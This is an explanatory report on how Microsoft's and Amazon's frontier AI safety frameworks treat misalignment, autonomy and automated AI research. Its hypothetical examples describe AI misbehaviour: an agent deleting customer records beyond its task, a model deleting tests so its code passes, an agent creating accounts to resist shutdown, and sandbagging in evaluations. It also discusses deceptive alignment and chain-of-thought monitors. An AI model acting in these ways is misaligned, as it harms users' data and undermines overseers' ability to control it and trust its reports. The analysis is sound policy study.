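# How Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere treat misalignment in their frontier AI frameworks

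## Misalignment, frontier frameworks and the promises made in Seoul in 2024

A frontier AI framework is a document in which a developer explains how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. By March 2025 there were twelve, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

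Several of the twelve frameworks came out in February 2025, around an international AI summit in Paris. They included those of Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere, a much smaller Canadian company that builds language models for businesses. None of these three listed misalignment, meaning roughly a model acting against the intentions of the people who built it or use it, as a risk of its own. How much this matters depends on what the term covers and on what the companies had promised to write about.

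### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

Misuse is when a person uses a model to cause harm. For example, a man misuses a chatbot when he asks it to write an email that appears to come from his neighbour's bank so that he can get her password. The chatbot does what he asks, and the bad intention is his.

Misalignment occurs when a model pursues aims or takes actions that its developers and users did not intend. Suppose an office manager gives an AI agent (a model that can operate software as well as produce text) access to the customer database and asks it to clear the error messages by Monday. The quickest way is to delete every record that triggers an error, so the agent does that and removes four hundred customers. This requires no hidden plan, only a difference between the goal the agent acted on and the one the manager had in mind. In the extreme case, which researchers call deceptive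 alignment, a model appears to share its developers' objectives while they are watching and secretly pursues conflicting ones.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down an AI system. If the manager notices the deletions on Saturday, cancels the agent's login and restores a backup, her agent was misaligned but she never lost control of it. If the agent has meanwhile set up other accounts and keeps deleting, she has lost control, at least of that system. Misalignment is the most discussed cause of loss of control, though a person could also bring it about on purpose. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, based its threshold for self-copying on a model that someone had "prompted to do so".

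In the frameworks, autonomy means how much a model can do without human help. It is an ability, whereas misalignment concerns what a model tends to do. Serious danger requires both, since a very autonomous model may behave well and a misaligned but less capable one may do little more than wreck a database. Developers can measure autonomy fairly directly by setting a model longer and harder tasks. Tendencies are harder to test, because a model might behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested. That is one reason a company might write rules about autonomy and leave misalignment out.

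### Why the source of the harm changes the safeguards

Most of the familiar safeguards are designed to stop a harmful person from misusing an obedient model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, restrict who may hold an account, and protect the weights (the model's learned parameters) from theft. These measures would have done little to help the office manager. She was an authorised user and her request was innocent, so the agent had no reason to refuse it and a filter would have had no reason to block it.

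Misalignment also affects when a developer needs to check a model. Outsiders can misuse a model only once they can reach it, so a developer worried about them can reasonably put its main check just before release. But a misaligned model can do damage as soon as the developer's own staff start running it, perhaps with access to code and servers that no customer would get. The first version of Anthropic's policy (2023) separated "deployment risks", which come from people actively using a model, from "containment risks", which come from merely possessing one. Its two examples of containment risks were the theft of a model that could help make weapons, and a model that "autonomously escapes during internal use". Containment risks therefore governed whether Anthropic could continue training a model, separately from whether it could sell access. The company also wrote that autonomous systems could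 become a source of catastrophe "even if no one deliberately intends to misuse them".

The clearest early example of a safeguard against the model itself comes from Google DeepMind (2025), Google's AI laboratory. Its main measure was an automated monitor that scans a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers, for signs that it is working around its overseers. The laboratory also proposed "control evaluations", in which testers check whether the safeguards would hold even if the model were trying to defeat them. The developer must then argue either that the model is too weak to undermine human control substantially, or that a monitor that has passed such a test would catch it trying. Once neither claim holds, the model has reached a further level, for which Google DeepMind had research in progress but offered no safeguard.

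Safeguards against misuse and misalignment overlap. Narrow permissions restrain a careless AI agent as well as a dishonest employee, and strong security around the weights would also hinder a model that tried to copy itself elsewhere. A framework designed only to address misuse may therefore provide some incidental protection against misalignment, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for testing for misalignment.

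### How a capability threshold works

Nearly everything in these frameworks depends on the capability threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the version in force when Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere published, contains the most careful definition. It defines a threshold as a level of ability, fixed in advance, which signals that the existing safeguards would leave meaningfully more risk than before and that the developer must strengthen them. In effect, the developer promises that if a model reaches that level, stronger safeguards will be in place.

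For example, a model reaches Anthropic's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them.

Anthropic promised its full set of tests only for models that were "notably more capable" than the last one it had tested thoroughly. That meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in the algorithms) or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Testers also have to draw out everything a model can do, because a model that underperforms in the test looks safer than it is.

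The developer then compares the results with the threshold. Anthropic's 2024 policy put the burden of proof on the company, which had to show that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold. If it could not, it would act as though the model had crossed it.

For models that reach the weapons threshold, Anthropic required a stricter deployment standard that holds up against persistent attempts at misuse, and a stricter security standard that protects the model weights from most non-state attackers.

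The last step is deciding whether to release the model. The company may release it if the required safeguards are in place. Otherwise, it must hold back or find an interim way to reduce the risk. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), this decision depended on risk scores. OpenAI graded each risk low, medium, high or critical, before and after mitigation. It would deploy a model only if every score after mitigation was medium or lower, and develop it further only if every such score was high or lower.

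Because models improve between tests, a threshold also needs a margin. In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. It planned to set warning thresholds low enough that a model would trigger them before it could reach the dangerous level between tests.

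A capability threshold is probably not enough, because it sets when a company should act but not how much risk the company is willing to accept afterwards. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compared the early policies with practice in older industries and found this gap "especially concerning". American aviation regulators allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but no AI developer had set a comparable figure. The paper suggested a limit such as a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

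The method is even harder to apply to misalignment. With weapons, the developer can specify the person being helped (a science graduate), the help that person gets, and the baseline for comparison (a search engine, say). When a model has an unintended aim, there is no such person. In 2025, Google DeepMind based its threshold on a precondition instead. A model crosses it once it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". This threshold is usable but unusual, since it depends on what the developer is unable to rule out.

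### What the earlier frameworks said about autonomy and misalignment

By the first week of February 2025, the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind covered misalignment to different extents. Anthropic had a threshold for models that could automate the work of a junior researcher or dramatically speed up AI development, and it expected to require a strong argument about "the risk of models pursuing misaligned goals" at that point. OpenAI tracked "model autonomy" as one of four risk categories, with a critical level for a model that could copy itself out of the company, survive and replicate with minimal instruction, or conduct AI research entirely alone. Google DeepMind had at first defined autonomy as a kind of misuse and left "Misaligned AI" for future work. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) reported that DeepMind added its deceptive alignment thresholds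 on 4 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit. In the updated framework, DeepMind declined to give an opinion on how likely deceptive alignment was.

So a company that sat down to write a framework that winter had worked examples to copy from, although the fullest treatment of misalignment was only days old. (All three laboratories have rewritten their documents since. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 of April 2026, for instance, deals with automated AI research and misalignment together, as *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains.)

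### What the companies promised in Seoul

Most of the later frameworks exist because of voluntary commitments that the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen companies had agreed to them. Nine were American: Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta, IBM, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, the Technology Innovation Institute and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI had joined by 7 February 2025.

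In the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in Paris. Each had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced, explain how it had chosen them, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. It also had to describe how it would find and apply mitigations, and what it would do if a model reached a threshold. In the extreme, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the thresholds. They also promised to assess risk throughout a model's life, including before and during training "as appropriate", rather than only just before release.

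The Seoul commitments did not list any risks, and did not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. They came closest to describing a source of harm when they asked companies to consider the "foreseeable use and misuse" of their models, a phrase that suggests harm caused by people more than by the model itself. Companies could base thresholds on capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which customers would use the model, or something else, provided that it was possible to tell whether a model had crossed them. Companies were to take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". The commitments applied only to frontier AI, which the text defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company whose models trailed the leaders could argue that little of the text applied to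 it.

Governments described the risks of frontier AI more specifically than the companies did in the commitments they signed in Seoul. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), guidance for the previous summit, listed misuse, loss of control and societal harms as separate risks. In Seoul, ministers signed a statement that counted a model's ability to evade human oversight among the possible severe risks, as part of the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

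The three companies' executives already differed in emphasis on the day. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, spoke of risks that "may emerge at the frontier of AI development". David Zapolsky of Amazon stressed transparency about how companies manage potential risks. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, praised the industry for turning to "the most pressing concerns", which he said included disinformation, data security, bias and keeping humans in the loop. He wanted companies to consider every possible risk but focus on those "most likely to create problems if not properly addressed".

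The commitments set no penalty for companies that failed to deliver, and several did fail. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, shows six signatories with no framework by late 2025, including Mistral AI and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices instead, and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its devices. The frameworks that companies did publish often scored poorly. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve of them and calculated that a company that adopted every best practice found among its peers would reach 54%, three times the median score. It also criticised commitments that were too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them.

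A company may still address a risk that its framework leaves out. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that many developers already have broad policies on AI risk and use frontier frameworks for the extreme risks that ordinary methods may not handle. But loss of control is among the most extreme risks, and some companies working from the same Seoul text did include it. METR's March 2025 comparison included nine frameworks from companies other than the three early laboratories. Two of these, from the South Korean internet company Naver and Elon Musk's xAI, covered loss of control by name, although xAI conceded that its plans for testing and limiting it were "not yet fully developed". Meta and G42 covered only weapons and cyberattacks. Microsoft had a category for advanced autonomy and Amazon one for automated AI research, while Cohere's categories were malicious use and harmful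 outputs.

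## Microsoft's first framework, February 2025: autonomy as a capability to be measured

Of the three companies, Microsoft came closest to treating a model's autonomy as a danger in its own right. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) tracks three capabilities. Two involve helping a person develop a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or carry out a highly destructive cyberattack. For these, Microsoft looks for uplift, the extra ability a model gives that person beyond what other tools give. The third, advanced autonomy, is a model's ability to complete expert-level tasks, including AI research, without human help. The definition mentions no attacker, and Microsoft set out to measure this ability without explaining how it would lead to harm.

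### From screening to release

The procedure begins with a screening test, which Microsoft calls a leading indicator assessment. The company builds many models for speed or low cost and did not want to put all of them through a full examination. So it first measures six general abilities that it regards as precursors of the dangerous ones:

- general reasoning
- scientific and mathematical reasoning
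- reasoning over very long inputs
- spatial understanding and awareness
- autonomy, planning and the use of tools
- advanced software engineering

Testers measure these with benchmarks, standard sets of problems used to compare models. A benchmark qualifies only if the best models typically score below 70% on it, since a test that every strong model passes can't reveal a stronger one. It must also measure an advanced ability such as mathematical reasoning, rather than skill at a particular job such as predicting financial markets, and have enough questions to even out the randomness in a model's answers.

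Microsoft screens a model if one of its teams is aiming for frontier abilities or expects the model to have them. It also automatically screens any model whose pre-training (the long first phase, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data) used more than 10^26 FLOP. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Ten thousand chips, each doing a million billion of these a second, would take just under four months to do 10^26.

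The compute trigger is meant to catch models whose capabilities their own teams underestimate. Microsoft acknowledged that the link between pre-training compute and performance is imperfect, and promised to revisit the figure as developers found other ways to improve models, such as letting them compute for longer while they answer. Microsoft screens a model during pre-training, afterwards, and again before release. It then repeats the screening at least every six months, because fine-tuning and better tools can make an old model more capable.

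Only models that show "frontier capabilities" go on to the deeper assessment. A footnote defines these as a significant jump beyond the existing frontier in one of the six abilities, or better than frontier performance in most of them. On a literal reading, a model that matched its strongest rival in all six would not get the deeper assessment. Yet the text Microsoft had agreed to in Seoul counted models that match the most advanced ones as frontier AI. This difference matters more as the frontier rises. If the best models on the market could already do several days' work unaided, Microsoft could release another one just as good without rating its autonomy.

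In the deeper assessment, testers look for the three tracked abilities directly. They try to draw out everything the model can do by fine-tuning it for the task, giving it tools or having several copies work together. Microsoft wanted them to match the resources of the people they are worried about. That rule is sensible for weapons but odd for autonomy, where there may be no such person. The testers also record any doubts about the validity of their tests, and outside experts take part "as appropriate".

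Microsoft then considers safeguards in the wider system, social and institutional factors, and how much the model adds to existing tools, including models that anyone can download. Comparing a model with existing tools makes sense for weapons, because a model that explains how to make a poison adds little danger if a free model already explains it equally well. The comparison doesn't carry over to a model's own actions. If an agent deletes a company's customer records, the loss is no smaller because a competitor's agent could have deleted them too.

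Microsoft rates each of the three abilities low, medium, high or critical. It may release a model rated low or medium under its ordinary rules for responsible AI. If any rating is high or critical, it must review the model further and apply measures to lower the risk, including security measures. A high rating requires protection against insiders and most criminal hacking groups, with encrypted weights that only a short list of people can access. For critical models, Microsoft expected to need tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, but it conceded that security practice would have to mature first.

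With the mitigations in place, staff test the model again. If it still rates above medium, they add more mitigations and repeat the test. If Microsoft finds a risk that it cannot mitigate sufficiently, it promises to "pause development and deployment" until mitigations can address the risk. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks that existed by December 2025.

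The executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. They receive the model's risk ratings from before and after mitigation, with a written case that the risk has been reduced to low or medium, that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the mitigations and documentation make the model safe to release. Microsoft also promised to publish each model's risk classification and the relevant evaluations, except for dangerous or commercially sensitive details.

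Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve companies' documents against 65 criteria. They gave Microsoft 75% for explaining who decides on release and on what basis, and no company scored higher. They gave its promise to pause only 25%, because Microsoft had not tied it to thresholds clear enough to make the decision unambiguous. This is a matter of missing detail for weapons but a bigger problem for autonomy, as the levels show.

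### The four levels of advanced autonomy

Microsoft defined the levels mainly by how much work a model can finish without help. The hours and days below are how long the work would take a person, though the model might need only minutes.

| Level | What the model can do alone | What Microsoft must do |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A small number of basic tasks, including software tasks that take a person less than an hour | Follow its ordinary rules for responsible AI |
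| Medium | More complex tasks, including software tasks worth a few hours of human labour, but a person must step in when complex errors arise or the operating environment changes | Follow its ordinary rules for responsible AI |
| High | Either a range of general tasks worth several days of human labour, while correcting complex errors itself, or the vast majority of coding tasks at the level of human experts | Review the model further and apply mitigations |
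| Critical | The whole process of AI research and development, at a fraction of the cost of human labour, which greatly speeds it up | Review the model further and apply mitigations |

Suppose a haulage company wants to convert its invoices to a new file format, which would take a programmer about three hours. A model does most of the work alone, but the file server's address changes halfway through, and the model stalls until a programmer redirects it. This model rates medium for autonomy under the framework, so Microsoft may release it.

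A stronger model writes the company a complete replacement for its invoicing program, a task that would take a programmer about a week. When the first version fails several tests, the model finds and fixes the faults without help. This model is rated high, so Microsoft must tighten the security around its weights, review it further and apply mitigations, and may not release it until the rating comes down.

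Neither rating depends on whether the model does what its users intend. The model that converts invoices would still be rated medium if it quietly deleted the ones it could not read, and the model that writes the invoicing program would be rated high even if it always followed its instructions.

There are gaps between the levels. A model that could do one full day's work and correct its own mistakes would be too capable for medium but would fall short of the several days' work required for high. Classifying it would take judgement, which Microsoft's qualitative thresholds were meant to allow while the science is young. The step from high to critical is much larger. A model that did half of a laboratory's AI research would still be rated high, because critical requires full automation. The difference between high and critical affects the security Microsoft applies but not the rule on release.

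The definition of advanced autonomy includes AI research, but only one of the category's four levels mentions it. Stelling and colleagues described advanced autonomy as "essentially AI R&D", which fits the critical level well but the high level poorly, because the high level is about general labour and coding. They may have been supplying a rationale that Microsoft left out. OpenAI gave one in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, published two months after Microsoft's document, where it wrote that models that help to improve AI could create "new challenges for human control of AI systems". Microsoft listed a very similar ability in its table but did not express this concern.

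### How could a mitigation lower an autonomy rating?

Since the stronger model is rated high, Microsoft has to bring its risk down to medium or lower. The framework's examples of mitigations include training models to refuse to give out harmful information, documenting their limits and prohibited uses, monitoring for abuse, and giving customers and employees channels to report problems. Microsoft may also release a model to a small group of trusted users first.

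Nearly all of these mitigations protect against people who use the model. This fits the document's opening, where Microsoft describes the framework as a way of tracking abilities that "could be misused to threaten national security or pose at-scale public safety risks". That wording is slightly ambiguous, because an ability might pose a risk to public safety without anybody misusing it, and Microsoft drops the word "misused" when it introduces its three categories a page later. So the framework leaves room for a model that causes harm by itself, though few of the mitigations address that case.

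Refusal training suits the weapons category well because it can change a model's rating. Microsoft's lowest level includes a model that "does not respond" to queries about attacks with these weapons, so a model might know a great deal about nerve agents and still be rated low if it reliably refuses to discuss them. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes how the company did this training with Phi, its family of small models. Testers attacked a model, the team used the results to choose new safety training data, and they repeated the cycle until they judged the model safe enough to release. After several rounds, the Phi-3 models produced on average 75% less harmful content.

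The autonomy table has no such wording. Its levels depend on what a model can complete, and a model trained to refuse harmful requests would still write the haulage company's invoicing program, because that request is harmless. Microsoft could train the model to refuse every programming job longer than a few hours, which might lower the rating to medium, but few customers would want a model that refused the work it did best. Refusal would still help against a person who used a capable agent for a long and complicated fraud, but not in a case like the office manager's.

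Re-rating a model after mitigation is also awkward. In the first assessment, testers draw out the model's full ability, partly by fine-tuning it. Doing the same to the mitigated model may undo much of its refusal training and return it to the original rating. Otherwise, the new rating shows only how the model behaves when testers don't try to draw out its full ability. Microsoft did not specify which approach it would take. For weapons, the less thorough test is defensible where customers can't fine-tune the model. That defence is weak for autonomy, because a model can use its abilities without an attacker.

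The surest way to lower the rating from high to medium is to take the ability away, by training the model less on long tasks or by releasing a smaller one. This meets the table's criteria, but Microsoft gives up the improvement it had paid for.

Microsoft could instead restrict the system around the model. It might make the model stop every two hours until a person approves the next step, deny it access to the live invoices, or withhold the passwords it needs to install its own program. The model would then behave much like a medium-rated one. Microsoft allows system-level mitigations to count in its assessment, so this is probably the most natural answer. But the model would still have the ability, and if another team or customer connected it to more tools and removed the pauses, it would again behave like a high-rated model.

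The third approach is to leave the ability alone and show that the model is unlikely to misuse it. Google DeepMind has moved in this direction for automated AI research. According to Stelling and colleagues, it lists measures that include limiting what a model can access, monitoring and escalation, auditing, and "alignment training", which aims to give the model the intentions its developers want. Google DeepMind then judges whether these measures have reduced the likelihood of severe harm to an acceptable level.

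It isn't clear whether Microsoft could do the same, because it described the goal in two ways. In one sentence the mitigations must keep the model's "risk level" at low or medium. In another, staff re-evaluate the model to make sure its "capabilities" rate low or medium. If the test is risk, a closely supervised model could pass without becoming less capable, but the four levels would no longer be enough to decide, and executives would have to judge how much supervision turns a high into a medium. If the test is capabilities, Microsoft could never release the model that writes the invoicing program, however well it behaved, and would have to weaken it or pause.

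A more specific list of mitigations might have forced Microsoft to choose. Stelling and colleagues scored the list at 25%, partly because the company had not tied any measure to a particular kind of risk. They said a model with strong cyber abilities may need different measures from one that can automate AI research.

The mismatch is worst at the critical level. A model that could automate AI research would probably do much of that work inside Microsoft, where customer documentation and a cautious release to trusted users are irrelevant. Under the security rules, only the core research and safety teams would have access to its weights, and they are the people most likely to use it for AI research.

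### Monitoring the model's reasoning

One item on Microsoft's list could catch a model misbehaving on its own initiative. After describing its abuse monitoring, Microsoft added that it also uses other forms of monitoring "as appropriate", such as automated monitoring of chain-of-thought outputs. If the model cannot get the invoicing program to pass its tests and writes in its reasoning that the quickest solution is to delete the tests, a monitor that scans the reasoning could flag this before the haulage company installs the program.

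Stelling and colleagues read the sentence as another precaution against abusive customers, and gave Microsoft 5% for its measures against loss of control. The median company scored 6%, and the highest, OpenAI, scored 30%. Their reading is plausible given where the sentence appears, though the words "other forms of monitoring" don't rule out a wider purpose. Even a wider purpose would mean little without more detail, because Microsoft did not specify what a monitor should look for, which models it would cover, or who would act on an alert. Google DeepMind, by contrast, proposed to test whether its monitor would catch a model trying to evade it. Microsoft dropped the sentence from the revised version, its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which otherwise leaves the four autonomy levels unchanged.

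Microsoft explained its short list in general terms, saying it was concentrating on abilities that could emerge "in the short-to-medium term", while "longer-term or more speculative capabilities" were the subject of research at Microsoft and elsewhere. It didn't name those capabilities, so loss of control may or may not have been among them. Stelling and colleagues gave Microsoft no credit on this point because it had not justified leaving out loss of control or manipulation. Microsoft promised to revisit the list frequently and to discuss improvements to the framework every six months.

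If Microsoft considered loss of control too speculative to include, it drew the line in a strange place. The framework has a level for the full automation of AI research, which implies that Microsoft thought this could happen in the short to medium term. Loss of control is one of the main reasons to fear such automation, so it is hard to see why a company would prepare for it but put off the question of whether people could still direct the system.

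### The case for measuring ability alone

There is still a good argument for Microsoft's approach. A model with limited abilities can do only limited damage, whatever its motives. Safety researchers call this an inability argument. Stelling and colleagues list it as one of the three usual ways of arguing that a model is safe, along with control arguments (the safeguards would hold even if the model had dangerous abilities) and alignment arguments (the model is unlikely to attempt harm). Inability is the easiest of the three to test, because abilities are easier to measure than tendencies.

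Ability is a sound proxy up to a point, partly because it also covers causes of harm that nobody has thought of. Microsoft has to pause and examine any model with a high rating, whether a fraudster would exploit it, it has a hidden aim or it tends to delete things. A company that listed misalignment as a separate risk, and then tested for it badly, might conclude that its model was safe and release it. On the strict reading of the re-rating rule, Microsoft's framework would be among the toughest, because good behaviour could never offset a high autonomy rating. That may be a reason to doubt that Microsoft meant the rule strictly.

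That point is roughly the boundary between medium and high. Below it, the safety argument rests mostly on the model's inability to do serious harm, although a medium model can still wreck a customer database, and Microsoft would have to rely on its ordinary rules to prevent that. Above it, the model can do serious harm, so Microsoft needs a control or alignment argument instead. Google DeepMind's framework has the beginnings of both. The second version of OpenAI's framework separates the safeguards required against misuse from those required against a misaligned model that gets around human oversight. AI Lab Watch's critical commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls OpenAI's standard for both "super vague", but the framework at least makes clear that there are two problems to solve. Microsoft's framework requires the model's rating to be lowered, but the safeguards it offers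 for doing so mostly address misuse.

The proxy also depends on the model performing honestly in tests. Stelling and colleagues warn that an advanced model might conceal its dangerous capabilities, which researchers call sandbagging. If the model that can do a week's work deliberately fails the longer tasks, Microsoft will rate it medium and release it. Fine-tuning the model on the task gives Microsoft's testers some protection, since it may bring out an ability the model was holding back. But the method was appealing because it worked whatever the model's motives, and it might not work on a model with a motive to hide its abilities.

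The measurements are unreliable even when a model performs as well as it can. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), published two months after the framework, described scientifically valid evaluation of generative AI as "nascent". It added that many widely used benchmarks translate poorly to real-world settings and that benchmarks were not advancing as fast as AI itself. Microsoft's screening consists entirely of benchmarks, and a model that the screening does not flag never receives an autonomy rating.

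## Amazon's framework, February 2025: automated AI research as a route to weapons risk

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, published in February 2025, tracks three abilities: helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, helping them carry out cyberattacks, and automating AI research and development. Amazon includes the third mainly because faster research could produce models that are better at helping with weapons and hacking. Microsoft put the full automation of AI research at the top of its autonomy scale, but Amazon left out the rest of the scale, so a model that could do a month's programming on its own would not need extra safeguards for that reason.

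Amazon uses the term Critical Capability Thresholds for the levels at which it must act. It defines them as capabilities that could cause significant harm to the public "if misused", so the definition assumes that a person misuses them.

### Who would misuse an AI researcher?

That assumption suits the weapons threshold. A model crosses it if it can give expert-level, interactive instruction that enables someone without expert knowledge to reliably produce and deploy a weapon. A textbook can describe how to grow a bacterium, but an interactive model could also suggest what went wrong from a photograph of a failed culture.

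A model crosses the cyberattack threshold if it would enable a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, to find new and valuable vulnerabilities and automate exploiting them. For both weapons and cyberattacks, the model must provide material uplift beyond public research and tools such as internet search. Amazon can measure this uplift in a controlled trial that compares a group attempting a task with the model to a group attempting it without.

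The threshold for automated AI research does not mention an attacker or uplift, so it is less obvious who would misuse the model. The most likely person is a customer. For example, a criminal group with money for chips but no researchers could rent access to an Amazon model that can do everything an AI laboratory's staff can do. The group could then tell it to build a second model that knows a great deal about pathogens and never refuses a request. Amazon's weapons threshold might not catch this, because the rented model may know little biology and Amazon would not get to test the second one. On this reading, the AI research category covers a risk that the weapons threshold could miss, and public release is the right time to check for it.

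### The AI research threshold, clause by clause

A model reaches Amazon's threshold if it could take over from human researchers and "fully automate" the making of frontier models, from research through development to deployment, where those models will pose a severe risk. Its examples of severe risk are faster development of enhanced weapons and of hacking methods.

Amazon's threshold requires a model to replace human researchers, which is much harder than helping them. A model that wrote all of a laboratory's code and analysed all its results would not meet it if people still had to choose which experiments to run. Amazon didn't specify how good the replaced researchers must be, whereas Anthropic's 2024 policy specified a junior researcher. A model could also cross Anthropic's threshold by dramatically speeding up AI development, but it must meet all of Amazon's conditions because Amazon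 joined them with "and".

The model must also fully automate research, development and deployment. In research, people devise better ways to build a model and test them on a small scale. In development, they prepare the data, run the training for weeks or months, and fix whatever breaks. In deployment, they put the finished model on servers where customers can use it. Including deployment is strange, because the danger of an AI that can design and train a stronger successor doesn't depend on whether it can also manage the launch. Under a literal reading, though, an AI that could do everything except the launch would be below the threshold. Amazon could not stay below it just by keeping a person in charge of launches, because the threshold depends on what the model could do, whether or not Amazon lets it.

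The last clause, about models that will pose severe risk, could narrow the threshold a lot or hardly at all. An AI that can build any frontier model can presumably build a dangerous one, in which case the clause adds nothing. But a strict reader could ask for evidence that the resulting models *will* be dangerous, which is hard to provide for models that don't exist yet. Amazon did not say which reading it intended.

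In a two-sentence explanation above the threshold, Amazon says that automation could speed up the discovery of AI capabilities needed "for solving global challenges". It then warns that automation could also speed up the development of models with enhanced weapons or hacking abilities, "or other severe risks". That last phrase might cover a system that improves itself until people can no longer direct it, but Amazon never mentions such a system or describes any safeguard against it.

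An AI that builds its own successor could create two different dangers. In the case Amazon describes, the successor is better at designing pathogens, and somebody uses it to make one. Amazon can prevent this by testing the successor for weapons knowledge before anyone outside gets access. Loss of control could happen without anyone seeking a weapon. In that case, the AI has trained its successor in ways its human supervisors didn't follow, and the successor has aims they didn't intend. They give it the next round of research because its test results look excellent. A test for weapons knowledge would not reveal the problem, so the supervisors would have to check the research itself or limit what the AI could do while carrying it out.

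### When people still do a tenth of the work

The word "fully" matters even to someone who worries only about weapons, because research can speed up enormously before it is fully automated. For example, a team looking for a cheaper way to train a model might take ten weeks over each attempt, with steps that have to happen in order. The team spends nine of those weeks writing code, running small experiments and analysing the results. In the remaining week, the senior researchers decide which results to believe and what to try next.

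Suppose an AI does the nine weeks' work almost instantly. Each attempt then takes about one week, so the team makes ten attempts in the time one used to take. In general, if an AI does a share *p* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, the work goes 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. A share of 50% doubles the speed, 90% gives a factor of ten, and 99% a factor of a hundred. This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists usually cite as a reason for pessimism, because the part that doesn't speed up limits the whole. Kwa, a researcher at METR, applied similar reasoning to programmers. Faster coding can raise their output only so far if the other parts of the job are a strict bottleneck.

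In this example the AI has not replaced the human researchers or fully automated anything, so the model would still be below Amazon's threshold even though the team could be making progress ten times as fast. An uplift study, one of the test methods Amazon lists, might measure this speed-up because it compares what people achieve with and without a model, but that result would not show that the model had crossed the threshold.

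Amazon also set only one threshold for each ability, with no equivalent of Google DeepMind's warning thresholds. The evaluations team must notify senior executives once a model exceeds a threshold, but the framework does not require anyone to report that a model is approaching one.

This approach has a reasonable defence. If the danger lies in the models the research produces, then ten times as many models means ten times as many tests, and each new model must still pass the weapons and cyberattack thresholds before release. Faster research then mainly adds to the testers' workload. This defence holds as long as testing can keep up and only released models cause harm. Someone who fears loss of control would care more about that last human week, and about whether the senior researchers can still judge nine weeks of work that they did not see anyone do.

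### How much AI was speeding up AI research in 2026

The ten-week team is hypothetical, but something similar was apparently happening at Anthropic by late 2026. METR staff spent eleven weeks there, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is fairly uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when models from other laboratories are included.

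According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up competitors. Outside readers therefore have to take some of the conclusion on trust.

The doubling measures overall progress, while the factor of ten measures how fast researchers work. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains how doubling overall progress could require a speedup of about ten times in researchers' work. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her argument has three steps.

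1. Models improve partly because developers use more computing power and partly because they find better methods. If AI speeds up only the search for methods, that search has to more than double its pace for overall progress to double. For example, if each source normally supplies half of the progress, the search must go three times as fast, because half of three plus half of one is two. Cotra settles on a range of two to three.
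2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and chips to run experiments on. If the two matter equally and the number of chips stays the same, the pace of discovery rises only with the square root of labour. Going two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times the labour.
3. The easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster, so the boost from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. This takes Cotra to a rough figure of ten.

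She calls the figure very uncertain, though it is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff have reported informally. If she is right, a company's researchers can work ten times as fast as before, and its models can improve twice as fast, while those researchers still have their jobs and Amazon's threshold has not been met.

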